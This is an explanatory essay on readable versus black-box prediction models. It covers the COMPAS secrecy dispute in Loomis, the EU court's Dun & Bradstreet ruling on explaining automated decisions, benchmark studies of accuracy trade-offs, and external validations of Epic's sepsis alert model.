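Eric Loomis challenged the secrecy of COMPAS in Wisconsin. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, but he said he had driven it only afterwards. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, the judge who sentenced Loomis to six years in prison cited a COMPAS report that rated him high risk. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the calculation was secret, so he could not challenge its scientific validity, and because the tool took gender into account.

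In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court unanimously ruled against Loomis. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) summarises the decision as allowing judges to consider the score if they observe certain limits and cautions. Loomis's sentence stood because the judge had also relied on independent factors. The court required a written warning in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score, but it did not order the company to disclose anything. Among other things, the warning must tell judges that the company has invoked its trade secrets to withhold how the tool weighs its factors.

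The warning that the formula is secret gives a judge little help in deciding how far to trust the score. Brandon Garrett, whose commentary Rudin and colleagues quote, observed that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. A judge who doesn't know how much a defendant's age has already raised the score cannot sensibly adjust it for something the tool leaves out, such as a new drug treatment programme. The company says the agencies using COMPAS have full access to its logic, but this access does not extend to defendants. In 2020 Rudin and colleagues reported that the company was trying to make the model public under a patent.

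The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view of secrecy in a case about a phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had judged her not creditworthy enough, using an automated assessment. Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of other scores from the same period so that she could check her own.

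In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The company must explain these concisely and intelligibly, even if the calculation is complex. It does not satisfy the right by merely handing over "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" or by describing every step in detail. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell customers how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

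If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A national law cannot give trade secrets general priority, as Austria's did.

Like Burrell, the European judges treated secrecy and complexity as separate obstacles. With a two-variable model, the formula and the explanation are nearly the same. The invented 23-year-old could learn in one sentence that the prediction would have been "no" at age 33 with the same three convictions, or at 23 with none. That sentence would help someone contest an individual decision, but it would not show whether the line is in the right place for everyone else.

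CK relied on a right that covers decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas a human judge sentenced Loomis and gave other reasons for the sentence. Neither court required anyone to replace a secret model with one that people can check. The Florida results suggest that Wisconsin might have lost little accuracy by doing so.

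## Heart disease screening and tabular benchmarks: what readable models cost in accuracy

In Florida, a model with two input variables predicted new arrests about as well as COMPAS. In predicting bicycle hire, additive models without heat maps made errors about twice as large as those of models with them. Anyone choosing between a readable model and a black box needs to know which result is typical. Researchers have studied this mostly on tabular data, which have one case per row and one input variable per column.

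### When readability has a price

Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, defines the trade-off between accuracy and readability in terms of sets. Let H be all the models a developer could use, L(h) the error of a model h, and h* the model with the lowest error. The accurate models are those whose error exceeds the lowest by no more than a tolerance ε:

H_A = {h in H : L(h) ≤ L(h*) + ε}

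A developer who finds a readable model in H_A can have both accuracy and readability. If H_A contains no readable model, there is a trade-off, and its size is the extra error of the most accurate readable model.

Whether there is a trade-off therefore depends on how much accuracy people are willing to lose and what they count as readable. If a readable model is one percentage point less accurate than the best one, there is a trade-off for someone who tolerates a loss of half a point but not for someone who tolerates two. Someone who accepts dozens of heat maps as readable will see a much smaller trade-off in the bicycle data than someone who accepts only curves.

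Additive models beat random forests on the pneumonia data, even though by this definition the best readable model can never beat the best model overall. This can happen because a training program returns only one of the many models it could have produced, and that model is rarely the best for new cases. So when one program's readable model loses to another program's black box on a benchmark, an accurate readable model may still exist.

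### Breiman's dilemma and Rudin's answer

The statistician Leo Breiman, who invented the random forest, made the classic case for putting accuracy first in *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001). He objected that statisticians fitted linear models and drew conclusions from the coefficients without checking how well the models predicted. If a model fits badly, its coefficients may be misleading, however easy they are to read. Breiman also thought that accurate prediction usually required complicated models, and he called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. He gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction.

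Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac (now FICO), disagreed with Breiman in a published comment. Hoadley had found that models with 27 to 36 variables performed equally well on test data. A readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that the Fair Isaac method was an exception.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and a co-author of the work on CORELS, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and urges people to use readable models for high-stakes decisions (*Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, 2019). In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), Rudin, Zhong and colleagues write that a post-hoc explanation may give a rejected borrower one set of factors when others decided the case, and the borrower cannot check.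 They would allow black boxes where a model is 100% accurate, where nobody needs a reason, or where no readable model is practical.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, suggests that Breiman saw a conflict between simplicity and accuracy because he considered only two kinds of simple model. One was the linear model, which forces risk to rise or fall with age at a constant rate. The other was the tree produced by CART, a 1984 program Breiman helped write. CART builds a tree by rules of thumb, without searching for the best whole tree. Breiman's B for the trees' predictions therefore reflected only the trees CART could find, and better ones may have existed. Computers can now search for those better trees, and additive models cover much of the range of flexibility between linear models and random forests.

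Rudin came to this view while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York, using records that went back to the 1880s. Complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. But electrical engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team correct the data. Rudin told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that accuracy then rose well above that of the black boxes. If so, readable models can improve accuracy by helping people correct the data, an effect that a benchmark with fixed data cannot measure. The account comes from a committed advocate, though, and gives no figures.

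### Ten models of one health survey

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, ran a test with a tolerance fixed in advance. They used a 2022 US telephone survey in which 442,067 people said whether they had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. About 5.7% said yes. They trained ten models to predict this answer from others, such as age, weight and smoking. They did this for five random splits of the data, each time holding back a fifth of the respondents for testing.

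The main comparison used 37 answers. The table gives the average AUC of eight of the ten models.

| Model | Kind | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| TabICL | Tabular foundation model | 0.8440 |
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 0.8439 |
| Multilayer perceptron | Neural network | 0.8432 |
| EBM | Additive model | 0.8430 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.8430 |
| Random forest | Average of many trees | 0.8407 |
| Logistic regression | Linear model | 0.8405 |
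| TabPFN v2 | Tabular foundation model | 0.8395 |

CatBoost, the best of the boosted-tree models, scores 0.0009 higher than the additive model. Given 10,000 pairs of people, each with one person who reported a heart attack and one who did not, CatBoost would rank about nine more pairs correctly than the additive model.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues had decided beforehand to ignore AUC differences of up to 0.005, or 50 pairs in 10,000. They compared the additive model with each of its nine rivals on the same test respondents and calculated a margin of error for each difference. Even at the unfavourable end of that range, the additive model was less than 0.005 behind every rival. The researchers also trained versions of the models on only the 34 answers that the 2022 and 2023 core questionnaires had in common. When they tested these versions on 430,755 people from the 2023 survey without retraining,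 the additive model scored 0.8395 and CatBoost 0.8410.

The tolerance is generous for this dataset. All ten models lie within 0.0045 of one another, so even plain logistic regression is within 0.005 of the best. This is good evidence that the readable models lost almost no accuracy here. But the result reflects the data as much as the merits of additive models, since these survey answers contained very little that only a complicated model could use.

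Tabular foundation models, the newest kind of model in the comparison, are trained in advance on other tables. Given the rows of a new table whose outcomes are known, they predict the outcomes of the remaining rows without further training. TabICL used all 265,240 training rows and came first by a very small margin. It took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor to score 88,413 people, whereas the additive model took a tenth of a second. TabPFN v2 came last, probably because it worked from samples of 10,000 rows.

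### Two answers that gave away the outcome

Earlier models based on this survey often reported AUCs of about 0.89. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues used 39 answers instead of 37, all ten of their models also scored about 0.89 (0.8905 to 0.8933). The two extra answers were whether the person had ever been diagnosed with angina or coronary heart disease, and whether they had ever had a chest CT scan. People may well have had the diagnosis or the scan because of their heart attack. Researchers call it target leakage when an input is a consequence of the outcome and so reveals it.

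Removing the two answers lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, more than fifty times the gap between CatBoost and the additive model. So a developer who wanted a realistic estimate of accuracy would have gained far more from checking the inputs than from comparing types of model.

The additive model was as vulnerable to leakage as the others. Its graph for angina would presumably have shown a large step, but a good predictor can produce one too. To spot the leak, a reader would need to know when the angina was diagnosed, which the graph doesn't show. The researchers chose which answers to remove before training any model, so in this case they needed the questionnaire and some medical knowledge but no graph.

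Some leakage probably remains. Bin Tareaf and colleagues mention the time since a person's last check-up, which a heart attack would also affect. When the models used only 15 answers that people could give without having seen a doctor, the additive model scored 0.8225 and no other model did better. All these figures measure how well a model recognises people who have survived a heart attack and know it, so they are weak evidence of how well it would predict a future one.

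Readability helped the researchers investigate another fault, a gap in detection between men and women. At a cut-off meant to catch 85% of cases, the additive model caught 89.0% of the men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of the women's. The researchers deleted every term that involved sex, which reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 4.3. Some of the gap remained because other answers partly reflected sex. Adjusting the model's constant for each sex as well reduced it to about one point. The additive model made the source of the gap easier to see, but XGBoost had nearly the same gap, and giving it a separate cut-off for each sex worked equally well.

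### Hundreds of other datasets

A larger comparison, *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), tested modern additive models against black boxes. A later review of the field, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), describes the results as strong evidence against the supposed trade-off between performance and interpretability, but notes that they came from a narrow selection of datasets.

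Billa and colleagues tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets, counting four of the methods twice, once for predicting numbers and once for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. For numbers, EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data, did best. For yes-or-no outcomes, no method led consistently, and the researchers could not predict from a dataset's characteristics which would do best. A developer who tries only one readable method may therefore overestimate how much accuracy is lost by not using a black box. The study did not measure that loss because it included no black boxes.

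*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) contains the newest comparison with tabular foundation models, including TabICLv2, the successor to the model in the heart study. The comparison uses four collections of datasets where each case must be assigned to a class. The table gives the average share of correct predictions.

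| Collection | Datasets | Logistic regression | EBM | CatBoost | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 181 | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The additive model was about as accurate as boosted trees on two collections and one or two percentage points less accurate on the others. TabICLv2, a black box, was more accurate than the additive model on all four, by 1.4 to 5.1 points. On TALENT, the largest collection, the additive model was wrong about 22% of the time and TabICLv2 about 17%, so TabICLv2 made nearly a quarter fewer errors.

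The additive model did worse still at predicting numbers. On 119 datasets, its typical error was 0.601 of the outcome's standard deviation, compared with 0.537 for CatBoost and 0.479 for TabICLv2. In these tests, Rudin's claim that readable models match black boxes held up fairly well against the boosted trees but looks much weaker against the new foundation models.

One reason for caution is that Eisenberg and colleagues gave every model at most 1,600 training rows. The heart study had 265,240, and the foundation model had almost no lead there. More data may help an additive model catch up, but the two studies differ in too many ways to prove it. Results also vary widely between datasets, so a hospital or bank cannot use the averages to predict how much accuracy it would lose on its own records.

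Eisenberg and colleagues designed a method that recovers most of the lost accuracy. For each new case, a foundation model picks out similar training cases, and the program uses them to adjust a linear model that covers the whole dataset, so every case gets its own linear formula. On average, the method was 1.1 points less accurate than TabICLv2. A reader can check how one prediction adds up but cannot see why the foundation model chose those training cases. Unlike an additive model, the method also has no single set of graphs to inspect for faults.

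### Why noise can make simplicity free

Rudin and collaborators have tried to explain mathematically why simple models often do well. Their argument starts from the Rashomon set, which Fazelpour calls the set of accurate models. Breiman took the name from a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a murder.

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues show how much the models in such a set can differ, using FICO data on which borrowers would default on a loan. Most of the seven kinds of model they compared had AUCs between 0.789 and 0.806, while a random forest had 0.757. A readable model that adds up several small scores had the highest AUC. Models with similar AUCs relied on the same variable to different degrees. When the researchers scrambled an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, the error of the boosted trees rose by 18% and that of the readable model by 1%. They also found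 a decision tree with only seven end points that was about 72% accurate, the same as boosted trees and a deep network.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace this abundance of good models to noise in the outcomes. An outcome is noisy if people with identical inputs can end up differently, as when one of two similar borrowers happens to lose a job. The argument runs:

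1. Noise makes a model's measured error less certain.
2. The error on the training data then becomes a worse guide to the error on new cases, especially for flexible models that can fit accidents in the data.
3. The developer notices this when testing on held-out data, and switches to a simpler class of models.
4. In the simpler class, a larger share of the models are nearly as good as the best one.
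5. With so many good models available, some are likely to be simpler still.

To illustrate the first two steps, suppose one model is wrong in 10% of cases and another in 15%. If 20% of the outcomes are then flipped at random, the first model is wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26% of cases, and the second in 29%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, while the typical chance variation in the first model's score on 1,000 cases grows from about 0.9 points to 1.4, so the better model is harder to recognise.

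Semenova and colleagues express the second step as a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the Rashomon set R satisfies

true error − training error ≤ (2 / 3n) × ln(|R| / δ) + √((2σ² / n) × ln(|R| / δ))

Here n is the number of training cases, |R| is the number of models in the set, and σ² is the largest variance of the loss for any of them. R contains the models that are nearly the best for the whole population, so nobody can calculate the bound for a real dataset. But the bound still shows the direction of the effects. Noise increases σ², which allows a larger gap between the training loss and the population loss, while more data reduces the gap.

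The third step relies on a reasonable assumption about what the developer will choose. Semenova and colleagues imitated that choice by using held-out data to set the depth of a decision tree, and the best depth fell as they added noise. They observed the fourth step on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

The last step is a geometric argument. Suppose that for every complicated model there is a simple one that disagrees with it on at most 1% of cases. The simple model can then be at most one percentage point less accurate. If the complicated model is more than one point above the cut-off for the Rashomon set, the simple model must be in the set too. A large set has room for many complicated models that disagree with each other too often to share the same simple model, so it must contain many simple models.

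### Where the argument fails

The last step depends on the simple models being close to the complicated ones. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues think this generally holds for small decision trees, which can imitate deeper ones. It fails for additive models without terms for pairs of variables if the outcome depends on a strong interaction. For example, if a lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is on, no sum of two separate curves can approximate its behavior, even if many complicated models describe it well.

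The Rashomon set can also be tiny. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues give the example of outcomes that follow a complicated rule without any noise, where a simple model will probably lose accuracy. A simple formula that imitates a finished black box will probably lose accuracy too, because the black box's outputs contain no noise. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate work on images and language, where the label is usually certain (a photograph of a chair always contains a chair). The argument that simple models can match the accuracy of complex ones is therefore strongest for predictions about people's futures, such as crime, illness and debt.

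A large Rashomon set guarantees that a simple model exists, but someone still has to find it. According to Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, CART rarely finds a tree in the set. The set's size is also hard to measure. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) warns that the set can look smaller than it is, depending on how the models are written down. It suggests checking whether many different methods perform equally well, because the set may then be large and contain readable models. The ten nearly equal scores in the heart study fit this pattern. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues advise developers to train black boxes first, then try to match their accuracy with a modern readable method.

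The foundation model TabICLv2 had a clear lead on datasets with no more than 1,600 training rows, although the argument implies that simple models should do especially well on small, noisy tables, which have too little data to support anything complicated. One possible reason is that some of those datasets contain little noise. Another is that the argument concerns models that learn only from the dataset being analyzed, whereas a foundation model has already learned from other tables which patterns are plausible.

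### Keeping the black box and explaining it

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from small differences in accuracy. If an explanation can convey nearly everything that a readable model would, a developer might as well keep the more accurate black box and explain it. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tested how much explanations convey by trying to rebuild a model's predictions from them. They took one curve per input variable from each explanation, then predicted each new case by adding up its values on the curves and a constant, which was the only thing they fitted.

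They did this for four kinds of black box on 13 real datasets, with explanations from several methods. One was SHAP, which the data scientists in the census study had used. Another, partial dependence, sets one variable to the same value for everyone, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values to draw a curve. The table gives average AUCs for predicting the real outcome.

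| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes, average of four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the data | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME, another explanation method | 0.845 |

The predictors rebuilt from SHAP and partial dependence came close to the additive model. Selbæk and Hammer argue that explaining a black box with separate curves loses the same information as fitting an additive model, namely the interactions between variables. They prove this for partial dependence when the inputs are independent. The black box itself can still use the interactions to predict. On these figures, a developer who replaced it with the additive model would lose 0.017 of AUC and learn little that the curves had not already shown.

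The additive model in this comparison had no pair terms, so adding them as heat maps might have recovered some of the 0.017. The choice of explanation method also matters. LIME did worse here than a plain linear model. In the heart study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues applied LIME to their additive model, so they could check its output against the model itself. It got about half of the ten most important variables wrong.

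Models with similar AUCs can still make different predictions, which is a more serious problem for anyone looking for faults. Selbæk and Hammer also compared the rebuilt predictors with the black boxes' own outputs. The SHAP curves accounted for about 80% of the variation in those outputs and the partial dependence curves for about 70%. An additive model's curves account for all of the variation in its outputs. Someone who checked a black box's SHAP curves would be checking a slightly different model from the one in use, and would not see any faults in its interactions.

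## Sepsis alerts: a simple model that hospitals could not inspect

People can also check a model without looking inside it, by comparing its predictions with patients' outcomes. Researchers at the University of Michigan did this with the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning score that hundreds of American hospitals use, and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. The model used a type of formula that people usually consider readable, but Epic did not publish it.

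### A linear formula in hospital software

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of the people who die in American hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the first signs are vague and doctors miss many cases. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, updates it every 15 or 20 minutes, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

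Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, describe the first version as a penalised logistic regression, which Epic developed with records from three healthcare organisations. Like the two-variable model of reoffending, it adds up weighted inputs. "Penalised" means that the training program minimises not just the prediction error but a total such as

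prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

where each w is a weight and λ sets how much large weights count against the model. This particular penalty pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero, so the finished formula can be shorter than the list of inputs the developers started with.

Accounts differ on who could read the formula. Epic told TechTarget that customers had "complete transparency into the sepsis model" and that hospital administrators could see the full formula and its inputs on their own systems. If so, hospitals that had bought the software could have inspected it. As with COMPAS, secrecy rather than difficult mathematics kept patients and researchers elsewhere from doing the same.

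### The test in Michigan

External validation means testing a model on people from a place that did not supply its training data. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) did this for Epic's sepsis model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, using 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. They measured an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

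The hospital sent an alert when a patient's score reached 6. The table sorts the stays by whether the score reached 6 and whether the patient had sepsis.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, even though it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Alerts could help most when doctors had not treated the patient in time. The model flagged 183 such patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

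False alarms also burden staff. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works 'substantially worse' than claimed, researchers find* (2021) quotes a podcast interview in which Anand Habib, a doctor in San Francisco, described a patient with lung disease who was short of breath and had a fast heartbeat. The software flagged the patient for possible sepsis two or three times a day, and each time the nurses wondered whether they were failing the patient.

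The Michigan researchers traced much of the gap in accuracy to how Epic had defined sepsis. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Epic's own analysis measured something different from the researchers' analysis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he thought it was of little use to a hospital.

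Epic replied that the researchers had skipped the fine-tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and had picked a threshold that produced more false alarms. Neither point explains the low AUC. A higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms but more missed cases, and AUC does not depend on the threshold. The researchers' threshold of 6 was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested. Fine-tuning was limited because the first version had fixed coefficients, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026), so a hospital could apparently change when alerts appeared but not how the model ranked its patients.

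Epic's stronger argument was a study from Colorado in which its model was more accurate than the warning score the hospitals already used, so even a poor model may improve on what a hospital has. Results also varied a great deal between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across more than 800,000 patient visits at nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or other illnesses.

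### Scores that followed the doctors

Kamran and colleagues then tested whether doctors could learn anything from the model that they did not already suspect. In 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, they looked for the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, as a sign that a clinician was treating or testing for sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers took each patient's highest score up to a cut-off time, then repeated this with earlier and earlier cut-offs. For comparison, they built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but none of the doctors' orders.

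| Predictions counted | AUC of Epic's model | AUC of the simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | Not reported |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Before a blood culture order | 0.53 | Not reported |
| Before any sign of treatment or testing | 0.47 | 0.51 |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. Kamran and colleagues suspected that the model's scores had relied on clinicians' own judgments, partly because antibiotics were among its inputs. When a doctor ordered antibiotics, the score went up, so the model seemed to predict what the doctor already believed.

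That probably accounts for only part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. Earlier predictions are also based on less data, and even the simple model, which doesn't use orders, lost 0.09. Epic's model lost 0.15, and the difference of 0.06 roughly measures how much more Epic's model depended on what clinicians had done.

### What a reader of the formula could have found

Anyone with a list of the inputs could have raised the question about antibiotics. In a September 2021 headline, the health news outlet STAT blamed the model's failures on its choice of variables, more than two years before Kamran and colleagues published their measurements. So inspection helped, although the first Michigan test had already shown that something was wrong.

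A doctor checking each weight for the wrong sign would have had no reason to question the one for antibiotics, because patients on antibiotics are more likely to have sepsis. To see the fault, the doctor would have had to ask when the hospital learns each input and whether a warning is still useful by then. The diagnosis of angina in the heart-attack survey posed much the same problem.

The weights in the formula would not have shown that the developers used billing codes to decide what counted as a case of sepsis. A reader would have had to find that in the documents describing how Epic built the model.

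Nor could anyone have worked out from the weights how many cases the model would miss in Michigan, because that depends on Michigan's patients. Even a model that behaves identically in two hospitals can be much less useful in one of them. In the first Michigan test, the model flagged 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of stays without it. At a hospital where only 2% of stays involve sepsis, the same two rates would give

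0.33 × 0.02 / (0.33 × 0.02 + 0.17 × 0.98) = 0.04

so 4% of alerts would be right instead of 12%, and staff would have to examine about 26 patients to find one case. Only local records can supply these numbers.

### A more accurate model that is harder to read

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the first Michigan study appeared, according to its statement in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review). Hospitals received the new version in 2022. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own records before using it, according to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

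Epic also replaced the linear formula with gradient-boosted trees, the same kind of model as XGBoost, so the new version is much harder to read than the old one. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 visits to four American health systems. For the second row of the table, they set each model's threshold to catch 60% of cases.

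| Range across the four health systems | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better at every site. It also kept an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But Epic changed the inputs, the definition of sepsis, the training data and the type of model together, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from using a less readable model. A linear model with the same corrections might have done nearly as well.

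Dutta and colleagues tested the second version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, without showing the scores to clinicians. The AUC was 0.89 for the definition of sepsis they had used to train the model, and 0.94 and 0.85 for two other definitions. It did not fall when they excluded predictions made after an order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it dropped to 0.75 when they excluded predictions made after the first lactate test.

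These figures make the model look somewhat better than it is. In 68% of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and such patients are easy to rank below people with sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital, the AUC was 0.75. This figure is fairer to compare with the 0.63 from 2021, which came entirely from hospitalized patients.

The AUC also depends on how researchers count predictions. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when each patient counts once, with their highest score, but 0.62 when every score counts separately. Counting every score separately is closer to the situation of a nurse who looks at a single score.

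False alarms remain common. At one threshold that Dutta and colleagues tried, the model flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of cases, and staff would have had to examine about nine patients for each case they found. The first version in Michigan caught only 33% of cases, and staff would have had to examine about the same number of patients for each one.

### Testing in place of understanding

Some philosophers think that medical models should be judged by results like these, and that it hardly matters whether anyone can read them. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) calls this position reliabilism and discusses two versions, the first published by Alex John London in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because it worked. London argues that medicine and machine learning both produce useful tools faster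 than they produce knowledge of causes, and that explanations based on such incomplete knowledge often mislead. Requiring an explanation of how a model works would therefore hold it to a standard that drugs do not have to meet. London would test models as medicine tests drugs, preferably in randomised trials that measure patient outcomes.

Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma proposed the second version in 2021. They argue that a doctor can trust a model on four grounds: validation, checks that its results are robust, its record of past successes and failures, and expert knowledge. They accept that transparency can help but do not think it is enough to justify trust.

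One trial of Epic's model supports London's emphasis on outcomes. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, reports that emergency patients whose doctors could see the warnings received antibiotics sooner than patients under usual care and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial was published in 2022, before the second version was widely used, so it presumably tested the first. A score that ranked patients poorly in Michigan could still help patients in Cleveland, and nobody could have learned that from the formula or the AUC. The effect may depend on the hospital, since Kamran and colleagues cite another study in which the model did not lead to faster treatment with antibiotics.

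Models often reach patients with much less testing than London has in mind. MedCity News reported in 2021 that makers of most decision-support software only had to show that it was "substantially equivalent" to an existing device, and that the US Food and Drug Administration had never reviewed many of the models hospitals used. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that the agency applied the same standard in 2026 when it cleared a rival sepsis alert from Bayesian Health. Under that standard, a new model can reach the market without a trial showing that it helps patients.

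Grote mainly objects that models are less portable than drugs. If a drug trial included the relevant kinds of patient, doctors can usually expect a similar effect elsewhere, although philosophers of science dispute how far this holds. A model may fail at another hospital in the same city because staff there label records differently or use different equipment. Grote cites a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was poor.

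Epic's second version is even harder to compare with a drug, because each hospital trains it on its own records. Tests at two hospitals therefore examine two different models. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another. London's standard seems to require a trial at each hospital, which few could afford.

Grote also objects that good average results do not tell a doctor whether to trust the model about a particular patient. Doctors who know only that the model passed a trial can do little except defer to it, but knowing which inputs produced a high score would give them some basis for overruling it. This worry is reasonable, but it assumes that doctors would use the information well. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the model's formula were often less likely to overrule its mistakes.

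Grote argues that Durán and Jongsma's conditions are too vague to apply. They define a reliable model as one more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a slight improvement on a bad model could qualify. Epic's second version would easily meet that test, but this doesn't help much in deciding whether a hospital should act on its alerts.

Grote prefers models that are readable by design, partly because a model that relies on medically sensible inputs should behave more steadily in new places. The first version of Epic's model fits this view poorly, because it had one of the simplest forms available and its accuracy still varied widely between hospitals. Grote accepts, however, that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work elsewhere, and doubts that regression models and decision trees can replace deep networks in areas where the networks do extremely well.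 Grote mostly hopes for deep networks with some readable parts.

### When patients and practices change

A hospital's own test can also go out of date. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) cites a STAT analysis in which the accuracy of Epic's first version dropped significantly over time. Dutta and colleagues saw no such decline in the second version, but they followed it for less than six months.

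The model can change the medical practices on which its accuracy depends. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics, those orders count towards the definition of sepsis that Wong, Currey and colleagues used, so the alert is more likely to be counted as correct. But if early treatment prevents organ failure, a correct warning is recorded as a false alarm. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small in their study, but they say that the problem has no standard solution.

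With a readable formula, someone who saw a large weight on antibiotic orders could predict that the score would shift if the hospital changed its prescribing rules. The German doctors used similar reasoning when they removed a blood test from their readmission model because the hospital had changed how it took the measurement. But the formula would not show how much accuracy the model would lose. Testing would show that only after the change, and testing on past records would miss a fault like the asthma rule, which matched those records.

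Hospitals can keep using a model even after a test has clearly shown that it performs badly. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that in August 2025, four years after the first Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

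## Handwritten digits: flat pictures of a model with 784 inputs

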